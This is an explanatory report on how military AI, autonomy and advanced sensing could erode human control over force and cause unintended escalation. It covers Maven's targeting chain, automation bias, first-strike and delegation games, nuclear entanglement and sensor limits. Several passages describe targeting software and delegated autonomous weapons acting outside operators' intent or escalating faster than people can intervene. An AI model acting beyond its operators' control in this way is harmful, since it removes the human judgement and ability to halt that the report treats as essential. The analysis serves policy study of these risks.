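# Loss of human control and unintended escalation in military uses of AI, autonomy and advanced sensing

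## Human control and escalation: the terms and the systems

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets, steer weapons and plan operations. Critics of these uses have two main worries. One is that humans will lose control over force, meaning the practical ability to understand a use of force, decide on it and stop it in time. The other is that a crisis will escalate further than anyone intended. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant.

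Military AI may also have benefits. US officials argued in 2018 that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, acknowledges that software which reads warning data faster could give leaders more time to respond to an attack.

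### From sensor to strike

American officers call the steps for destroying a target, such as a mobile missile launcher, the kill chain. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Until recently, people moved data between these steps by hand, across eight or nine separate programs. The best-documented replacement is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is used by all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

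A drone films the wood, and its video joins more data than any staff could look at. The US headquarters for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

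Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in pictures, first label the launcher and draw a yellow box round it on the user's screen. An analyst then has to confirm or correct the label.

Maven can then propose and rank the aircraft or missiles within reach, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. Analysts can now also question large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief has described these models as helping to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Interpreting intent is a bigger step than finding vehicles, because intent isn't visible in a photograph.

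The user approves an option and orders the strike from the same screen. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the time from sensor to shooter has fallen from hours to minutes or less. After launch, an ordinary guided missile flies to the launcher that the user picked, whereas an autonomous weapon could search the wood and select a target itself.

Finally, somebody checks the result of the strike, usually through the same drone and satellite feeds. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, warns that commanders infer the effects of a strike from the data systems that informed it. If the software mistook a timber lorry for a launcher, the check may well record a destroyed launcher.

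In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the figures behind that conclusion measure speed and staffing, not error rates.

### Who decides, and when

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets, assessments or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain modern AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues,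 2025) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, a munition that loiters in the air and homes in on radar using simple tracking functions.

These definitions are workable, but governments have not agreed on them. States have no common definition of an autonomous weapon, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons. "Human control" has no agreed meaning either. Su and colleagues found that some countries may equate it with a human in the loop, and others with a human on the loop or something else.

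American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". It doesn't require a human in the loop. A separate briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

### Approval without control

Suppose an officer must approve every strike, and the software sends her 100 proposals in a two-hour shift. She has at most 72 seconds, on average, to review each one. She is formally in the loop, but whether she controls the strikes depends on what she can do in that time.

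Besides time, the officer needs information that the system has not narrowed for her. Annett and Giordano argue that software that ranks and filters the options has partly made the decision before she sees it. For example, she could carefully examine the top three proposals without learning that there was a fourth.

An officer who uses AI to label images needs to understand what the software is good at. Many AI models are opaque, meaning even specialists cannot reliably trace why a given picture produced a given label. An officer who doesn't know that the software does badly in snow has no reason to check its labels more carefully when it snows.

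The operator must also be able to stop the attack. If she is on the loop, she needs a working radio link and enough time to use it. One of the main attractions of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where an enemy has jammed communications, but nobody could call them back under those conditions.

People misjudge machines by trusting them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Su and colleagues describe operators who slowly come to mistake the software's suggestion for their own judgement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Training an officer out of one tendency can push her towards the other. Experiments are needed to measure how strong each tendency is among people who make military decisions.

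Some writers doubt that having a human in the loop is worth much. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from another Washington think tank, judged the benefit to be "little and declining". That judgment rested on argument rather than measurement, and it covered synthetic biology as well as AI. Accuracy doesn't require human control, and a tired officer in full control can still bomb the wrong building. But people who want human control usually have other reasons as well, such as having somebody to hold responsible and somebody who can call a halt when the politics change.

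### Three ways to lose control

A machine can act outside its operators' intent. The plainest cause is brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from those in the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Sabotage of the software could have the same effect. Testing and monitoring after deployment both help, but militaries do not always plan for the monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects in 2026. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300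 projects, some of them at an early stage.

A person can approve a machine's proposal without real judgement. In this case the machine works as designed, and the officer with 72 seconds to decide presses the button. The records will show a human decision. She needs fewer proposals, more time or better information; more software testing would not help her.

Even when every person decides properly, their combined actions can also escalate faster than anyone can manage. For example, two navies might be operating in a narrow strait. One commander moves a drone patrol closer, the other switches on a jammer, and the first sends aircraft to find it. A person gives each order, and each order is sensible, yet within twenty minutes the fleets are aiming at each other and neither government has met. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody has approved an order without considering it. Requiring a human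 to approve each strike would not help much, because nobody has both a view of the whole situation and the time to act on it.

### Escalation

The strait also serves to separate three kinds of escalation.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step that its author knows to be a step up. A navy that is losing a skirmish over an islet bombs a port on the enemy's mainland, hoping to frighten the enemy into talks.
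- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. A navy jams a coastal radar to protect a convoy, unaware that the radar also watches for nuclear missiles. The other side concludes that a nuclear attack is coming.
- **Accidental escalation** comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. A patrol boat's software mistakes a distress flare for a missile and sinks a coastguard cutter.

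The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a government from bombing a port, but they cannot prevent a software fault or deter a commander who does not realise that he is escalating. CNAS likewise argued that technological superiority does not ensure safety, because it may discourage attacks but not accidents. Real crises mix these kinds of escalation, as when a cutter sinks by accident and the reprisal is deliberate.

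Strategists often picture this as an escalation ladder, with peace at the bottom, all-out nuclear war at the top, and shows of force, limited war and limited nuclear use in between. The best-known version, in *On Escalation* (1965) by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs, more than half of which involve some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder is a useful picture, but it wrongly implies that both sides see the same rungs, when a step that looks routine to one may look enormous to the other. It also makes escalation look deliberate, though a government can slide into a larger war without choosing to.

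Crisis stability, a term that applies near the top of the escalation ladder, means that neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. It depends largely on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. A government that trusts its second-strike force can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but it has less reason to wait if it thinks its rival can find its submarines. Better sensors therefore matter as much to crisis stability as better weapons.

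Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It varies by country, and much of it is secret. Su and colleagues identify three parts of it where AI has or might get a role: warning of attack, targeting, and advice to decision-makers. None of these requires a machine with authority to launch, but a false warning could do great harm even if a president makes the decision.

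### What dual-use technology adds

Dual-use technology, such as a general AI model or an imaging satellite, has both civilian and military uses. Early versions of Maven used commercial satellite imagery, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, and Maven's language features have run on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model.

Buying such products saves a military years of development, but their makers designed and tested them largely for other work. Good performance at summarising contracts is no evidence of how well a model can interpret an enemy's intentions, and a brittle model may fail because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to run any frontier model (one of the most capable general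 systems) inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Their role is to advise, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress that a system which only advises can still shape a decision to kill.

Rivals can buy the same technology. In a separate commentary, CNAS (2018) warned that commercially driven advances would spread quickly and be hard to contain. By September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was treating this spread as fact. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, he attributed the spread of cheap precision strike to cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing. One careful military therefore cannot make a crisis safe by itself, because the other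 side may run similar software with less testing.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a war that AI caused, so researchers cannot calculate a rate and rely on indirect evidence. Strategic theory explains how a mechanism would work, but not how often it would occur. The historical record includes real false alarms and accidents, though most involved older machines. Experiments and wargames show how people make decisions, but with no lives at stake. Simulations can run a crisis hundreds of times with language models playing the leaders, but real leaders might behave differently. Reports from recent wars describe weapons in use, but armies and manufacturers control much of what becomes public. Official documents record what governments have promised.

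The shortage of data is worst for nuclear crises, where the stakes are highest. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few to train an AI system on, and researchers who want to estimate the danger have only the same few cases. CNAS went further and said that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of these technologies.

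## Theory: how fear of attack and better sensors can turn a crisis into war

Strategists worked out most of the theory of unintended war during the Cold War, with bombers, radars and submarines in mind. It explains how governments that all prefer peace can still end up attacking one another, even if people make every decision, and how the danger grows when each side can find and destroy the other's weapons. AI and new sensors matter to the theory mainly because they could make those weapons easier to find.

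### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the founding paper on this theory, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. He asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could turn a small risk of war into a large one.

The paper, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either could then fire in what he believes is self-defence.

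Suppose that whichever of two nuclear powers strikes first can destroy most of the other's weapons before they can be launched. Neither wants a war, but each has some reason to fear one and knows that the other does too.

### A first-strike game

A simple game-theory model shows how strong the fear of attack must be before a government acts on it. The table gives how bad each outcome is for one government. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument.

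| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The government waits** | 0 | b = 100 |
| **The government strikes** | a = 40 | c = 80 |

Being struck first is the worst outcome. Striking first is the least bad way to enter a war, but still much worse than peace.

If the government puts the chance that the other side will strike at p, its expected loss is pb from waiting and pc + (1 − p)a from striking. Striking has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than a/(a + b − c). With these numbers the threshold is 40/60, or about 67%, so the government would strike only if it thought an attack was more than twice as likely as no attack.

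The formula compares two mistakes. If a government attacks an opponent who would have waited, it needlessly suffers a loss of *a*. If it waits when the opponent was going to attack, it suffers a loss of *b* instead of *c*. Schelling derived his own criterion from the same comparison, and the threshold in his main example is 50%.

Suppose better sensors locate most of the opponent's missile launchers. A first strike would then destroy more of them and fewer missiles would come back, so a falls from 40 to 10. The threshold drops to 10/30, or 33%. A government that sees a 40% chance of attack would previously have waited but would now strike, even though it is no more aggressive and the opponent has done nothing new.

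The opponent's calculation also changes, even if its own sensors have not improved. Being struck first would now do it more harm, because fewer of its weapons would survive. If its b rises from 100 to 130, its threshold falls from 67% to 44%. Weapons that can survive an attack raise the threshold, because a government that can retaliate after being hit loses little by waiting. If b were only 85, the threshold would be 89%.

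Schelling's answer to his original question was less alarming than the burglar story suggests. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. Under these assumptions, the two sides' fears did not feed on each other. If both figures were below a threshold, each side could see that the other had no reason to strike, and both waited. If one side's figure was above it, its opponent would strike in self-defence, that side would foresee this, and war became certain.

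In the game above, a known 40% chance that one side will attack irrationally therefore stays at 40% while the threshold is 67%, but war becomes certain once the threshold is 33%. Sensors could improve for years without visibly affecting a rivalry, and then a modest further improvement could have a large effect.

In Schelling's model, fears of attack compound when the players are nervous or depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too. Both end up with a higher risk of war than they would have chosen together.

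Schelling found that if two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems, they do best to have none. This result assumes that a false alarm leads straight to an attack. But officers can check an alarm if they have time, so the speed of decisions matters as much as the quality of the radar.

### Defensive moves that look like threats

The players in Schelling's basic game understand each other's situation, but the political scientist Robert Jervis was more interested in governments that don't. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a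 fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right about that but overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

Misreading makes this worse, because a government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everybody else knows it too. If a neighbour objects to them, the government can explain the objection only by supposing that the neighbour was planning an attack. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested that any nation that felt threatened should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. The result is a pattern known as the spiral model, in which each side arms against the hostility it believes it has discovered and the other side takes this as confirmation.

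Surveillance fits the model well because the same satellite can serve defensive and offensive plans. A country might launch radar satellites to watch for troops massing on its border, and its neighbour might notice that they can also track mobile missiles. The neighbour might then scatter its launchers as a precaution, and the first country's analysts, seeing the movement in satellite images, might report that the neighbour is preparing for war.

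But a government can also be too slow to see a threat. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both the spiral model and the deterrence model, war results from policies that governments wrongly expect to make the other side comply. The deterrence model warns against concessions that an aggressor takes as weakness. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s, which so feared provoking an insecure Germany that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis (1988) concluded in *War and Misperception* that governments have gone to war both after overestimating hostility and after underestimating it. An analyst who sees launchers moving therefore cannot use the spiral model to decide whether to recommend reassurance or firmness.

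Perfect information would not end every spiral either. In a separate set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the lecturer prefers to reserve the term "spiral" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats spirals that come from real security competition separately. If each side's forces really can destroy the other's, accurate sensors will only confirm it.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When attacking is easier, it is too dangerous for states to wait for clear evidence of what a rival is doing. European governments believed in 1914 that attack had the advantage, and they hurried to move first, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Governments could make a similar mistake about sensors, since one that wrongly believes its missiles are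 easy to find has the same incentives as one whose missiles really are.

### When a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

Barry Posen, another American political scientist, considered a war already under way in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982). He examined NATO's northern flank, close to the bases that served both the Soviet Union's missile submarines and its ordinary fleet. An American captain hunting for submarines that threatened Atlantic convoys might sink one that carried nuclear missiles. Over a few weeks, such losses could wear down the Soviet second-strike force without anyone in Washington having decided to attack it. Posen warned that such pressures could drive leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted, unless they had recognised the danger beforehand.

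Later writers broadened the problem and called it entanglement. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment report applies the term to missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. Carnegie brought in Russian and Chinese teams because almost everyone who had previously debated the risk was American.

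China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker could mistake one for the other. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, the physicist James Acton imagines American forces hunting DF-26 launchers that they believe are conventional and destroying nuclear weapons by mistake. Image-recognition software would be little help, because it could identify every launcher correctly but a picture of the truck does not show which warhead is inside. The Atlantic Council (2021) describes the reverse case, in which a state fires such a missile with a conventional warhead and its enemy, unable to rule out a nuclear first strike, responds before it lands.

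Command systems are entangled too, because American early-warning systems have both nuclear and conventional uses. Acton (2018) pointed out in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach satellites and other assets far from the fighting. China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack early-warning systems in a conventional war, and even a limited attack could leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear one.

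Acton added two mechanisms to the familiar fear of losing one's forces. In the first, "misinterpreted warning", the United States misreads an attack meant to help win the conventional war as preparation for a nuclear strike. The second, the "damage-limitation window", arises from American plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can be launched. If leaders are about to lose the command system for those operations, they may feel they must act before they lose the option. Hackers could trigger either fear without damaging anything, because the victim may not be able to tell whether an intruder is only spying or is about to shut the system down.

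Acton thinks the United States could not disarm China or Russia now or in the foreseeable future, and he added a preface saying so after readers took him to mean that it could. He still sees a danger because political leaders may not fully understand how badly a disarming attack would fail.

Sceptics reply, with good reason, that a government that answers the loss of a satellite with nuclear weapons is likely to bring about the destruction it fears, and that its leaders know this. Jervis himself found it hard to see how errors like those behind earlier wars could have the same effect between nuclear powers. He made an exception for the last stage of a deep conflict, when leaders may come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the damage. In the game, p is then close to 100%, above all the thresholds.

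The risk of escalation may also prevent wars. A state can deter an enemy by making a fight dangerous in ways that neither of them fully controls, which Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model from 2025, gives a qualified version of this argument. The possibility of inadvertent nuclear escalation makes a conventional war worse for a challenger, so a defender can sometimes spend less on conventional forces and still deter an attack, but in other cases it needs to spend more. Entanglement could therefore make wars between nuclear powers rarer but more dangerous when they happen.

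### What new sensors can find

An ordinary satellite camera is of little use at night or through cloud. A radar satellite sends out its own radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works in both conditions. Its main limitation for this purpose is the revisit time, the gap between one image of a place and the next.

If a mobile missile launcher drives off at 40 km/h just after a satellite photographs it, an hour later it could be anywhere within 40 km, an area of about 5,000 square km. After six minutes it could have gone only 4 km, which leaves about 50 square km to search. Cutting the time between photographs by a factor of ten cuts the search area by a factor of a hundred, because area grows with the square of distance. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which narrows the search further.

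The launcher keeps moving after the last picture, though, while the attacker processes the image, orders the strike and waits for the weapon to arrive. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour, in which the launcher could drive 20 km in any direction and be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square km. Frequent pictures are therefore most useful to an attacker that has weapons close by or can correct their aim in flight.

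AI can pick out the few satellite pictures that may show a launcher and combine data from several kinds of sensor. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a launcher is in a certain valley. A radar echo that is five times as likely if the launcher is there raises the chance to 36%. An intercepted radio signal that is also five times as likely raises it to 74%, so two clues that are weak separately can together identify a target. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and 74% is much too high if one decoy truck produced both.

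Submarines are harder to find. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mainly listen for them with sonar. Software may learn to pick out an engine's faint sound from the noise of the sea, and cheap underwater drones could carry listening devices to many more places.

Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure magnetism or gravity very precisely, probably get more attention than their near-term value justifies. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A magnetometer 1,000 times more sensitive would therefore detect the same submarine at only ten times the distance, or less if natural magnetic noise drowned out the signal. Quantum instruments could also help a submarine navigate without coming up for a satellite fix, which would make it harder to find.

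### Whether nuclear forces can still hide

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear weapons are getting harder to hide. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by concealing them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and that better sensing is now doing the same to concealment. Different sensors can make up for each other's gaps, so their argument doesn't depend on any single breakthrough.

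States with small nuclear arsenals have the most to fear from this. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* lists potentially vulnerable nuclear forces in China, Russia and Pakistan among the reasons a conflict may be more likely to escalate to nuclear use.

The owners of these forces can, however, respond by parking launchers in tunnels, moving them under trees or in deep valleys, jamming radar satellites, and building decoys. The software that finds launchers can also help fool a rival's software, since an engineer can test thousands of decoy designs against a recognition program and keep the ones it mislabels.

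A disarming strike also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. An attacker facing 100 mobile launchers must detect, identify and track each one until impact, and then destroy it. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, the whole sequence works 66% of the time and about 34 launchers survive. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, about five would still survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6%. With a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be 37%.

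These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. This favors the defender in one respect, because a stolen code might reveal all the launchers at once, but a new kind of camouflage might also hide them all.

Having more missiles also protects the defender. Schelling imagined an attacker whose missiles each had a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's, and who wanted to leave fewer than 100. The attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, but more than 2,400 against a force of 800. A country that feared better sensors could therefore make itself safer by building more launchers, but its neighbours might well see them as a threat, which is another example of the security dilemma.

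On balance, the replies look convincing for large and varied arsenals, but weaker for a country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines at sea. The prospect of five missiles surviving should deter most leaders from attacking, since they could destroy five cities. But the defender will find that prospect less reassuring, because cautious planners will ask what happens if the enemy is luckier or better informed than they think.

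### How better sensing can keep the peace

So far in this game, better sensors have only reduced a government's losses from striking first. They also change p, the government's estimate of the probability that it is about to be attacked, and the optimists' argument depends on this second effect.

A hypothetical surveillance system detects 95% of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there are none. If a government in a crisis thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is preparing to strike, and the system raises no alarm, that estimate should fall to about 1%. The system would provide this reassurance in most crises, because most rivals are not about to attack.

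Jervis made a similar argument about inspection in 1978. When each side is willing to cooperate if the other will, inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers, which makes it less risky to cooperate now. In arms control, countries have long relied partly on satellites to count each other's silos and bombers. Under treaties such as New START (2010), the United States and Russia also inspected each other's bases to check the declared numbers. Jervis added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side won't turn aggressive later.

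Sensors can also expose a bluff. A leader who claims to have moved missiles to the border will win few concessions if a commercial satellite photographs them in their garage. Sensors can help confirm reassurances too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States, so that Kennedy would see no reason to strike pre-emptively. Kennedy had to decide how far to believe him. Today, a leader who says his forces have stood down can invite his rival to check with its own sensors.

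Governments may therefore gain by letting an enemy see more, because a rival that doesn't fear a surprise attack has less reason to launch one. Schelling even said that a state should improve its enemy's alert system at its own expense if that would persuade the enemy that it was safe from surprise.

If the alarm sounded in the crisis above, it would raise the government's estimate of the risk of attack from 20% to 96%. In a calm year, when the government had put the risk at 1%, the same alarm would raise it to 49%. A government whose threshold for striking was 67% would then wait and investigate. But a government that expected few losses from a first strike because of its sensors, and so had a threshold of 33%, would strike, even though about half of these calm-year alarms would be false.

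Whether a sensor reassures or threatens a country depends largely on what it reveals. A rival that uses satellites to count submarines in port learns how large the fleet is, but the submarines are no easier to destroy at sea. If the rival can also follow them on patrol, their owner loses the main reason it could safely wait. Schelling recognized this before most of the technology existed. He accepted that the US Navy had to search urgently for ways to detect submarines, but suggested that Americans should also hope the problem had no solution.

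### What the theory leaves open

The theory cannot be used to estimate how likely any of this is. In the first-strike game, the thresholds depend on losses that nobody has measured, and Schelling assumed the chance of an irrational attack rather than deriving it. The game shows that reducing the losses from striking first lowers the threshold, but not whether any real government has ever been close to it.

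Longer pathways are even more uncertain. Acton's pathway requires a conventional war between nuclear powers, an attack on warning systems, a misreading of that attack and a decision to use nuclear weapons. The theory doesn't establish how likely each step is. If each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole pathway has a probability of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 16 if each has a 50% chance.

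The models also treat each government as a single, calculating decision-maker. Schelling himself doubted this, and wrote that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, because its decisions depend on which interests and procedures prevail at the time.

Case studies cannot easily fill the gap. Jervis observed that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how often governments misread each other and nothing happens. A leader who thought an attack 90% likely isn't proved wrong when none comes, and a rival's true intentions may stay unclear even after the archives open. Jervis noted more than seventy years after 1914 that historians still could not be sure how the participants might have avoided the First World War.

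## Theory: speed, interacting machines and the pressure to delegate

In Schelling's game people make every decision, even when they rush out of fear. Armed forces now have software that can match a target to a weapon in seconds, so they also have to choose how much of each decision to leave to machines. The worry is that rivals will delegate more than any of them would like, and that their machines will then react to each other, or to something their designers didn't anticipate, before anyone can intervene.

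### Why rivals might both delegate

Suppose two navies in a narrow strait must each decide whether their ships' software may return fire by itself or has to wait for an officer. If the officer needs 30 seconds to decide, a missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 30 km in that time.

The table gives one government's expected losses, using invented numbers. The crisis adds 20 to its losses. Having the faster ships subtracts 20, and having the slower ones adds 40. Each navy that delegates also adds 15 to both governments' losses, because its software might mistakenly start a war that both countries would have to fight.

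| | The other navy waits for officers | The other navy delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This navy waits for officers** | 20 | 75 |
| **This navy delegates** | 15 | 50 |

This government loses less by delegating, whatever the other navy does. If the other navy keeps its officers in the loop, delegating reduces the loss from 20 to 15. If the other navy delegates, it reduces the loss from 75 to 50. The other government faces the same choice, so both delegate and lose 50 each, although they would have lost only 20 each if both had kept their officers in the loop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

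Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued that a weapon that doesn't wait for its operator has an advantage over a slower, remotely controlled one, and they expected the race for speed to lead towards autonomous weapons. They quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved faster than humans could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But Work conceded that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

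Work wanted to hold back as long as others did, so he was not quite describing a prisoner's dilemma. His position makes sense if accidents cause larger losses, for example if each navy that delegates adds 25 to both sides' losses instead of 15. A government that expects restraint from its rival then loses 20 by waiting and 25 by delegating, so it waits. If it expects the rival to delegate, it loses 85 by waiting and 70 by delegating, so it delegates too. Restraint can last only while each side trusts the other. With these numbers, a government should delegate once it sees more than a 25% chance that its rival has done so. If each navy that delegated added more than 40, a government would lose less by waiting whatever its rival did.

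Much therefore depends on how dangerous militaries believe their own software is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to think they will be careful: militaries want weapons that work, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Altmann and Sauer likewise accepted that commanders have a reason to keep people involved, because machines might fire on their own side too fast for anyone to stop them.

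But Horowitz also expects periods of hype, when people think a new technology works better than it does. A navy might then put the harm from accidents at 15 when it is really 25, and delegate when it should have waited. Later, people may instead distrust a system that has become reliable.

Being slow is also more dangerous for some states than for others. Horowitz, who had written about the problem in *When Speed Kills* (2019), argues that states will take more dangerous risks with AI the less they trust their second-strike forces. A state that distrusts those forces might fear losing a fast conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land) or pre-delegation (authorising field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). But he also argues that nuclear planners have always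 had to allow for conventional defeat, often at short notice. He doesn't think the evidence yet supports even a weak empirical claim about which effect will be stronger.

Governments that would prefer mutual restraint also have trouble verifying it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors could once tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no such instrument for software. Altmann and Sauer suggested that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one might be a checkbox on a screen, which a navy could tick again minutes after the inspectors left. They also proposed tamper-proof records of who or what ordered each attack. These would help an inquiry afterwards, but a captain in the strait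 couldn't use them to find out whether the ship opposite has an officer in the loop.

### Machines that answer each other

Once both navies have delegated, each machine's output becomes the other's input. Suppose each machine responds to the other's last action with one 1.2 times as strong. A warning shot of intensity 1 brings a response of 1.2, then 1.44, and the 13th response is more than ten times as intense as the warning shot. At one response a second, this takes 13 seconds. If an officer spends ten minutes reviewing each response, it takes over two hours, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other.

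With a ratio below 1, the exchange dies out. At 0.8, less than 6% of the original intensity is left after 13 moves.

The officers' review delays each step of the escalation without making it smaller, unless they choose a milder reply than the software proposed. A frightened officer may take ten minutes and still approve the proposal.

If the two sides respond at different ratios, each full exchange multiplies the intensity of the fight by the product of those ratios. If one navy answers at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, the product is 0.96, so the fight slowly fades. One restrained side can therefore be enough to prevent escalation, but not against every opponent. If the first navy answered at 1.5 instead, the intensity would grow by a fifth in each exchange.

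This can happen without anyone programming aggression. Two navies that intend to reply exactly in kind will produce a ratio of 1.2 if each overestimates the other's last action by 20%. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems that faithfully serve their own side's goals can still end up in conflict if those goals conflict. They also criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon be interacting.

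Two online booksellers provided a harmless example in April 2011, when their pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27% in every round until a human noticed.

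Altmann and Sauer imagined the military version with two swarms of drones deployed close together in a crisis. Software on one side misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. The other swarm then reacts to that response. Neither military could have tested this interaction beforehand, because the other side's software is secret. Altmann and Sauer limited the argument to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons, since a swarm facing riflemen has no opposing machine to trigger.

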